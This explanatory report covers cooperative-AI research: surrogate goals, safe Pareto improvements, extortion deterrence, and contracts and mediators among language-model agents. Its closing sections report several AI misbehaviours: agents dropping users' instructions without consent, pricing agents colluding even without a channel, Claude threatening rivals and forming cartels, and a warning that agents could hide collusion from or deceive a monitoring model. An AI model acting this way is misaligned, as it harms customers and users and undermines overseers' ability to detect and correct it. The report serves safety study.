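Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, which a fight would destroy. If their demands total less than 100, they split the remainder equally. A can demand 50 or 60. It thinks there is a 15 percent chance that B will demand 50 and an 85 percent chance that B will demand 40. Demanding 50 brings A 54.25 on average and demanding 60 brings it 51, so A demands 50 and there is no fight.

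Now suppose they agree in advance to limit any fight, so that a fight leaves each of them with 30. Demanding 60 then gives A 55.5 on average, so A raises its demand from 50 to 60.

| B's demand | What B gets without the agreement | What B gets with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 40 | 45 | 40 |

B is worse off in both cases. The agreement still works as promised, because if A demands 60 and B demands 50, each gets 30 instead of nothing. But A would not have demanded 60 without the agreement. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take more risks.

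B can protect itself by agreeing only if A's demand does not depend on the agreement. DiGiovanni gives two versions of this condition:

- **Participation independence** means that A makes the same demand as it would have made if B had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence** means that A makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known beforehand that B would not take part.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose A expects B to take part, so it commits to demanding 60. A's demand is participation-independent, because A still demands 60 if B stays out. But it is not foreknowledge-independent, because A would have demanded only 50 if it had known beforehand that B would stay out.

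Participation independence gives B a good reason to join. A will demand 60 whether or not B joins, and if B insists on 50, it gets 30 if it joined and nothing if it didn't. However, B may still be worse off than if A had never heard of safe Pareto improvements. If B never uses them, A's higher demand also makes a destructive fight more likely. Foreknowledge independence would prevent this, which DiGiovanni counts in its favour, but he finds it less clear exactly why agents should require it. He calls both definitions provisional.

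Whether the stricter condition is met may depend on the order of decisions. If Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal and then lets it decide how firmly to bargain, the agent will mind a threat to burn money as much as a threat to run ads, so it has no reason to take extra risks. If Bob instead decides how firmly the agent will bargain, knowing that he will add a surrogate goal later, he can take more risks.

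### Bargaining harder while staying out

B might also take A's willingness to use safe Pareto improvements as a sign that A fears conflict. B could then demand 60 and refuse to join. A cannot prevent this just by putting conditions in the agreement, because B is not a party to it.

To prove that agents do at least as well by being willing to renegotiate, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore had to assume that A does not expect B to punish it for being willing. The argument for this assumption is that A can offer B a better fallback than a fight, on the condition that B does not bargain harder against agents that use safe Pareto improvements. If B bargained harder, it would lose the fallback, which would defeat the purpose of bargaining harder.

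DiGiovanni reports two problems with this argument. First, B may not know the details of A's offer. An agent that worries about being exploited might deliberately learn only whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements, and demand more from every agent that does. Second, one of the programs in the paper offers the fallback to any opponent that renegotiates in a certain way, however aggressively, so the opponent has little to lose by asking for more. Making the offer conditional seems to solve the second problem, but he has not yet confirmed this formally.

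### Insisting on different improvements

Suppose A and B each demand 60 of a prize worth 100, and a fight would destroy the prize. A would like to replace the fight with a split that gives it 60 and B 40, while B would like the reverse. Both agents prefer either split to fighting, but if each accepts only its own favourite, they fight anyway. This is known as the selection problem.

The guaranteed minimum that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proposed avoids this problem because each agent gets only what it would have got by conceding. A and B settle on 40 each and waste the other 20.

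But an agent then does no worse by causing a clash than by giving in, which brings back moral hazard. If A demands 60, B gets 40 whether it demands 40 or 60. If A demands 40, B gets 60 by demanding 60 and only 50 by demanding 40. Demanding 60 therefore never leaves B worse off and can leave it better off, and the same is true for A. If both demand 60, each gets 40, less than the average of 48 in the random equilibrium of the demand game, where a clash destroyed everything. So this solution is attractive only if something keeps the agents from raising their demands.

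Which improvement the parties choose matters less when the threat is catastrophic. If carrying out the threat would kill millions of people, Bob would gain far more from getting even his least favourite improvement than from switching from that one to his favourite.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof also assumes that agents commit simultaneously, without influencing each other. Under this assumption, A cannot change its demand in response to B's decision to take part, so participation independence holds automatically. Real agents might commit first and announce it to put pressure on the other side. Advanced AI systems might also respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment, as well as the commitment itself. DiGiovanni says that in unpublished work the main argument does not seem to require simultaneous commitment, but that this needs a more careful check.

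A further assumption is that agents can verify what others would have done in different circumstances. B can easily see that A demands 60, but to know whether the agreement has made A greedier, B also has to know what A would have demanded if B had stayed out. This might be easier if A hands all its bargaining to an agent with a surrogate goal, since B might then only have to verify that A changed the agent's goal. DiGiovanni leaves this question open. B would also want to know that A had not picked an unusually stubborn agent.

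### Can owners ignore what they know?

Moral hazard can also undermine a surrogate goal that only one side adopts. In the earlier example, Bob's surrogate goal let Alice threaten to burn $100 instead of spending it on ads against him. Suppose leaving the market costs Bob $150 and Alice always carries out her threats. Alice's gain or loss is listed first.

| | Alice threatens to run ads | Alice threatens to burn money |
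|---|---|---|
| Bob leaves | $200, −$150 | $200, −$150 |
| Bob refuses | −$100, −$400 | −$100, $0 |

When Alice threatens to burn money, Bob would prefer to refuse, so he has a reason to replace his agent with a more stubborn one. If Alice expects this, she has a reason to go back to threatening to run the ads. In the worst case, both happen, so Bob's new agent refuses, Alice runs the ads, and Bob loses the $400 that the surrogate goal was supposed to save.

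Defenders of surrogate goals reply that Bob has to commit not to do this. He should work out how his agent would respond if ads were the only possible threat, and stick to that response whichever threat Alice makes. This is a good answer if he changes the agent's goal and immediately hands everything over to it, or if the dispute is separate from the rest of his business. It is less convincing over a long period, because Bob would have to know what he would have done in a world where nobody had thought of surrogate goals. DiGiovanni quotes a similar worry from Oesterheld, that people who expect to use surrogate goals in 20 years might train their AI systems differently in the meantime.

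Contracts could help in some cases. Two clients could each send a lawyer to negotiate, and pay the lawyers as if a harmless clash were as bad as a real one. Each lawyer would then have a reason to ignore a client who asked for a tougher line. But a client who expected this could hire a tougher lawyer from the start.

Competition could cause the same problem even if no owner intended it. If most threateners switch to harmless threats, firms whose agents happen to refuse more often will do better, and other firms will copy them. Threateners will then go back to harmful threats. A firm could try to earn a reputation for using surrogate goals honestly, so that threateners would burn money when dealing with it and harm only its competitors. Threateners would need to know that the firm's agent gives in as often as it would have without the surrogate goal, which is much harder to observe than whether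 the agent has one.

Making threats harmless could also remove threats that people want to keep. Suppose a ranger keeps a forest road safe and threatens to punish travellers who don't pay for it. If the punishment becomes harmless, the travellers stop paying and the ranger quits. Both sides may then be worse off than they were under the real threat. Firms might also use safe Pareto improvements to avoid price wars that benefit their customers.

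Sceptics also ask why people don't already use surrogate goals if they work so well. Perhaps people do something similar when they shout at each other instead of fighting, although fear of the police would explain that too. People find it hard to commit themselves, or to keep acting as if they care about something they don't. AI agents may be better at both, so the lack of human examples is only weak evidence against surrogate goals.

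### A surrogate goal for language models

Bob also needs an agent that can follow a surrogate goal accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

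The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all far behind current systems. Some models at first refused every threat, which would have made the test trivial, since they would have treated both kinds alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues rewrote the instructions to correct both problems, and then ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared four methods:

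- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** Scaffolding is ordinary code that calls a model several times. The first call decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, the second rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and the third responded to the result.
- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.** This worked in the same way, except that the second call went to a copy of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on 71 of the scenarios to do the rewriting.
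- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios to answer surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones, and tested it on the other 32.

The three-step scaffolding addresses one source of moral hazard: a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if its input shows that the threat is harmless to its owner. The call that makes the decision receives only an ordinary threat, with no mention of surrogate goals. If the first two calls work perfectly, the model must therefore respond to threats against the surrogate goal in the same way as ordinary threats. The owner could still tell the model to be more stubborn in general.

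Fine-tuning came closest to making the responses match. Both forms of scaffolding also worked well, while prompting did much worse. It is uncertain whether fine-tuning is better than scaffolding, because there is no good comparison of the two on the same model. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios because it often refused to rewrite the threats. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on those of the more capable GPT-4.

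Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects on the models' other behaviour. One test used 1,216 situations in which nobody had made a threat but a model could stop money from burning.

| Test | Prompting | Three-step scaffolding | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to ordinary threats | Changed noticeably | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied between models | Did well | Generally did well |
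| Money burning without a threat | Changed by just over 5 points if the model reasoned first, over 10 if not | Changed by at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Changed by about 9 points |
| Knowledge, mathematics and coding | Some models got much worse | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Prompting greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on the tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. It did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 much more likely to refuse to say whether it agreed with various statements. Scaffolding had the fewest side effects because it passes a question to the model unchanged unless the first call identifies a surrogate threat, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues favour it overall.

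These results are good evidence that an owner can give a language model a fairly precise surrogate goal when it only has to say yes or no, but they don't show whether threateners would believe in the goal or switch to harmless threats, because no threatener took part. Real targets can also do more than say yes or no. Bob could answer negative ads with positive ones, for example, but there is no obvious equivalent when Alice burns money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. Newer models would probably recognise and rewrite threats more reliably, but they might also see more easily that a threat to burn money is harmless, which would make separate calls more important.

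### How early choices could rule them out

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort by people. He wants to work on them now because a decision made before then, by an AI system or a person, could make them impossible. In one of his examples, A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands half, while B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both programs can renegotiate, they make the same demands, but fight without the device if the talks fail. If B rushed to commit first and left no room for exceptions, its program would have to set off the device when A refused.

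A sensible safety rule could have a similar effect. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, to stop it from drifting away from what they want. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. That depends on the system judging honestly whether the change is a surrogate goal and whether humans are out of reach, and a system that wanted to change its values for some other reason could falsely claim both.

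An agent that waits too long to adopt a safe Pareto improvement may also lose the chance if the other side is harder to persuade once it has made its own commitments. This gives agents another reason to commit early, although hasty commitments are one of the main ways to lose the option.

In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk began testing whether language models make such mistakes. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), where SPI means safe Pareto improvement, sets out a procedure for these tests and roughly describes which behaviour is clearly bad. The failures it lists include recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, even when a user asks for it. Others include misunderstanding what a safe Pareto improvement is and being overconfident about questions on which experts disagree. The tests are meant to start with simple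 conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

The findings so far are modest. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. It also says the Center is building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about the subject, but a staff shortage is slowing the work. DiGiovanni's impression in April was that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they can help with some tasks. He thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and he is unsure how much today's models can reveal about future ones. He wants to correct only specific, obvious mistakes, because training a model to bargain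 differently in general could have large, harmful side effects.

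## Laws, contracts and third parties that make threats less useful

Surrogate goals make a failed threat less harmful, but leave threats about as profitable as before. Laws, contracts and trusted third parties could make threats less profitable, or settle a dispute before anyone makes a threat. Each needs somebody to run it. Researchers have tested contracts between AI agents in simulations, but the arguments for extortion law and payment checks are still mostly theoretical.

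### Punishing the threatener

Baumann suggests in *Research priorities for preventing threats* that laws against extortion may be the main thing preventing it today. This is plausible, but he does not measure the effect of these laws, and he leaves open how anyone would punish a threatener in a world transformed by powerful AI.

A law can punish Alice for making a threat or only for carrying it out. Suppose she demands $1,000 from Bob and faces a 20 percent chance of a $5,000 fine, which averages $1,000. If the fine applies only when she presses the button, her expected cost of pressing rises from $500 to $1,500, and she profits on average if Bob pays more than 60 percent of the time. If the fine applies to any threat, she can at best break even, and only if Bob always pays.

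Because the fine is fixed, Alice would still gain $2,000 on average under the same law by demanding $3,000 from someone certain to pay. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that making threats more costly could lead threateners to make larger threats and demands. A fine that grew with the demand would reduce this problem.

Where no court has power over the threatener, potential targets can form a coalition and promise to punish anyone who threatens a member. But it is hard to get members to pay for the punishment. Suppose ten agents each expect to lose $400 a year to extortion, and every $100 that one of them spends on punishment prevents $300 of losses, spread equally among them. The agent that spends the $100 saves only $30. If all ten pay, each spends $100 and saves $300, for a net gain of $200. But an agent that lets the other nine pay saves $270 and spends nothing.

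Baumann describes this as a public goods game with unequal stakes, in which the most vulnerable agents have the most reason to contribute. An agent that bore half of the losses would save $150 for every $100 it spent, so it would contribute even if no other agent did. The coalition could also punish members that don't contribute, but someone would have to fund the punishment too.

Punishment also relies on threats. A state that promises to jail extortionists is threatening to harm people if they commit extortion. Most agents gain from this kind of threat, but an outsider may be unable to tell a coalition preparing to punish extortion from one preparing to commit it. Baumann warns that counterthreats can also escalate a conflict, with especially bad results for both sides.

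A coalition that punishes threats may not protect every agent. Its members might punish a threat only because they care about what the threatener would destroy. They would then not protect an agent with unusual values, unless they also objected to extortion itself.

### Blocking the payment

Blocking payments to Alice would also lower her gain. Baumann asks whether a bank or another authority could check for extortion before allowing a transfer. Suppose such a check blocks half of all payments made under threat, and Alice presses the button whenever no money arrives. She then profits only if Bob tries to pay in more than two thirds of cases, compared with one third without the check.

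The check doesn't change what Bob should do once Alice has threatened him. He should still try to pay if he thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will press, because a blocked payment leaves him no worse off than refusing. But if she is certain to press, the check raises his average loss from $1,000 to $5,500. Both of them therefore want the payment to go through, which gives Bob a reason to lie to the bank about what it is for. Delaying the payment would give a person time to investigate, but Alice could set a shorter deadline in response.

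The major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms for citizens captured by terrorists, but according to Baumann, only the United States and the United Kingdom keep to it. A ban on ransom payments may therefore need an enforcer who is not under pressure to save the hostage.

Payment checks also don't prevent demands for something other than money. Alice might want Bob to leave a market, share a password or vote a certain way. She may have less to gain from threatening him if compliance is hard to verify, because Bob could pretend to give in and then quietly undo what she wanted.

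### Contracts that change the payoffs

Two agents that cannot trust each other may be able to sign a contract that makes cooperation the better choice for both. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) shows this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Clifton's payoffs: −1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 0 for the defector and −3 for the other player. The contract requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

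| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better for each player whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, because a player gains 1 by defecting in the original game. Both players should sign, since each gets −2 without the contract and −1 with it.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a more general result for games in which every agent can see what is happening. If one agent can propose any contract and each of the others can veto it, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff. However, the proposer takes the whole gain, and the others get only what they would have got by refusing. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, because the total may then fall short of the maximum.

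In the button example, this result implies that Alice cannot use a contract to take Bob's money if she has not bound herself. Bob knows that she won't press the button, so he would keep $10,000 by refusing any contract. But if she has already rigged the button, refusing would leave him with nothing, so she can propose a contract that takes nearly everything he has. Contracts of this kind make empty threats worthless, but they let an agent that has already committed itself collect the full value of its threat.

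Christoffersen and colleagues also trained groups of two, four and eight agents by trial and error. In one game, agents ate apples that grew only if an agent cleaned a polluted river, and under a contract the cleaners received a reward for each piece of waste they removed. In another, an ambulance could reward the cars ahead of it for letting it through. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of all three sizes reached the highest total payoff with contracts. Agents that could reward each other but could not bind themselves to do so did little better than agents trained separately.

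In the river game with four or eight agents, ordinary training with contracts worked poorly. The agents did much better when they first practised under randomly chosen contracts and only then learned which ones to propose. The researchers designed the possible contracts by hand for each game, and the game enforced them automatically, so the agents did not have to devise contract terms or guard against breaches.

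### Language models that write their own contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language models propose contracts and vote on which one to use. The researchers compared this with several other arrangements in four games where each player gains by not cooperating. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. In the table, 0 percent is what the models would earn if all defected, and 100 percent if all cooperated. The last column gives results for a simulated population in which more successful models gradually replace the others.

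| Arrangement | Average result | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with records of their own and their past partners' conduct | 23% | Not calculated |
| New partners, with records of their own conduct only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| A contract | 80% | 100% |

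The models gained unequally from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 percent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 percent. Claude's results varied widely between games, but Tewolde and colleagues say it was sometimes too generous under contracts.

A contract's wording can matter as much as its terms. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of identical models cross a board of coloured squares. Each square required a chip of the same colour, so players often needed each other's chips. They could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke 32 percent of these promises on average, and one small model broke 94 percent.

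When the players agreed on a contract that a program could enforce, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without a contract. They both reached it only 46 percent of the time when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it during play. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually not quite enough to finish, but players with an ordinary-language contract proposed about half as many further deals, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

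On boards where only one player needed help, contracts enforced by a program raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's score. The stronger player did better when the contract divided points instead of squares. When it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gained an average of 7.4 points from a contract in which each player could promise at most 20.

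These are small studies of models that are no longer the most capable, and Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board. The agents could hurt each other only by refusing to cooperate or breaking a promise. The results are good evidence that contracts can prevent ordinary defection, but they don't show how well contracts would work against an agent with something like Alice's button.

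### Names, records and liability

A record of past conduct lets other agents refuse to deal with a known extortionist, but only if the extortionist keeps its name. Suppose Alice can register a new agent for $50, and others trust newcomers as much as anyone else. A ruined reputation then costs her at most $50. Others could trust newcomers less, or require a deposit that an agent loses if it makes a threat. Either measure would also burden honest newcomers.

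*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes checking identities as impractical, because software agents can create false identities more easily than people can. An identifier might therefore be more useful if it led back to the person or firm that deployed the agent. If that owner is liable for the agent's threats, a $5,000 fine may take the full amount from the owner, even if the agent's account holds only $200. Liability gives the owner a reason to choose an agent that does not make threats, but also a reason to avoid the fine by deploying the agent through a company with no assets. A court or registry would have to be able to trace ownership through such companies.

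Good records may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, reputation was the least effective arrangement tested, and adding information about how a player's past partners had behaved made it slightly less effective. This information should have helped the models distinguish a player that defected to punish a cheat from one that was cheating. Showing the models fewer past rounds tended to improve cooperation, perhaps because they handled long histories badly. More capable models might use the records better.

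A record can also help an extortionist. If it shows that Alice always carries out her threats, her targets will be more likely to pay, although trading partners may avoid her. Baumann expects that threats usually damage the threatener's standing, but notes that members of the mafia can gain respect by carrying them out. A registry is therefore most useful against agents that need willing trading partners.

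### Mediators and arbitrators

A mediator can make cooperation safe without transferring any money. Suppose Alice and Bob play a single round of their earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player can let a mediator choose their move, and both know the mediator's rule in advance. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

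If Alice delegates, Bob gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting on his own and 0 by cooperating on his own. If Alice does not delegate, the mediator defects on Bob's behalf, which is the best he could do himself. Delegating is therefore never worse for either of them than acting on their own.

Both players have to trust the mediator. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent could bribe it to report false information, and that possibly no single agent could prove this. On blockchains, the party that puts transactions in order can see them before they take effect and insert its own transactions to profit from them. An agent might also flood the network so that the mediator never receives its rival's commitments. Cryptographic proofs can show that a program ran as promised, but in 2023 they made even small neural networks run 10 to 20 times more slowly.

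An arbitrator, who hears both sides and imposes a decision, could settle disputes between agents whose instructions conflict, but at least one agent would then be unable to follow its instructions fully. In Anthropic's server experiment, the agents that lost the tournaments dropped their users' instructions without their users' agreement. Owners could decide beforehand what their agents may concede, as a client tells a lawyer how far to go in a settlement. But revealing this limit would encourage the other side to demand the full concession, so the owners might have to give it to the arbitrator in confidence.

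Referring the dispute to a person works best if that person has authority over every agent involved. Agents working for one company can ask the same manager, but agents working for rival companies may have no common superior. An agent that pauses to wait for an answer may also lose if its rival keeps working. To prevent this, both would need to stop at the same time, and the owner of a shared server could enforce the pause by suspending their access.

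### Promises of restraint by states

No court can force a powerful state to keep its promises, so such a state must reassure its rivals in other ways. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could do this if rivals feared that it would use advanced AI to end their independence. That fear could lead them to attack first, for the reasons Powell gave in explaining wars over shifts in power.

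A state can make a promise more believable by sending a costly signal, which means accepting some loss now or later. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Losing its reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops in a crisis |
| Installment cost | In the future, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base |
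| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving assets with a third party |

Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint. An aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would be just as willing to accept them. Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they make breaking a commitment worse for the state. The penalty may still be too small if the advantage from AI is enormous. A state that dominated the world might also care little about its reputation, and its leaders or their aims could change after it gained that power.

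One proposal is to keep many AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This avoids having to set a date for returning the chips, after which the US promise not to attack would lose its force. The United States might still try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking the rival.

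A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making the harmful act very difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might build AI systems that refuse to help overpower another country. Patell and Guest see serious problems with this. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed. Ordinary research by an AI system could still produce a decisive weapon. A guarantee that bound every later system might also make mistakes in those systems' goals harder to correct.

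A promise by the United States not to overpower a rival may prevent a war even if the rival doesn't fully believe it. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were overpowered and 20 if it started an early war to prevent that. It attacks if it thinks its chance of being overpowered is above 20 percent. It sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give such an advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplying these gives 24 percent, so the rival attacks. If the promise lowers the chance that the United States would use the advantage to 60 percent, the total falls to 18 percent and the rival doesn't attack.

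The promise also has to last only until the rival catches up. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei in which the prospect of punishment by voters made assurances more credible, but nobody has tested promises of restraint when one side could gain this much power.

### Truces and cartels

Agents that can make peace can also make deals at other people's expense. Anthropic tested this with a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and were each told to maximize their own profit. In this kind of game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost.

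When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under full competition, so the matching amounts to collusion only if the price stays above cost.

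The list can be enough because it lets each seller see a price cut and retaliate, so the sellers don't need to communicate. Suppose three sellers buy a product for $10, charge $14 and share 90 customers equally, so that each earns $120 a round. A seller that drops its price by a cent gets every customer and earns about $359 that round. If the other two then cut their prices to $10, it earns nothing in later rounds, and after two such rounds it has lost more than it gained.

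The contract that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma would also work well for a cartel. Sellers in a cartel cooperate by charging a high price and defect by cutting it, so a contract that fined price cutters would keep prices high. Customers, who did not sign the contract, would pay those higher prices. A court or platform that enforces contracts between agents would therefore need to reject those that benefit the signatories only at the expense of outsiders.

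The same conflict arises in training. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that teaching agents to work for a group may make them more willing to collude, while teaching them to compete may encourage threats and exploitation. Competition does not prevent collusion. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in the vending-machine simulation.

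Owners could record what agents say to each other and allow them to discuss disputes but not prices. That would address the private channel in Anthropic's experiment, but not the public list, which customers need to compare prices. Anderson also warns against relying on a second model to penalize collusion during training. If collusion still brings high rewards, the agents may learn to hide it from that model or work together to deceive the model.
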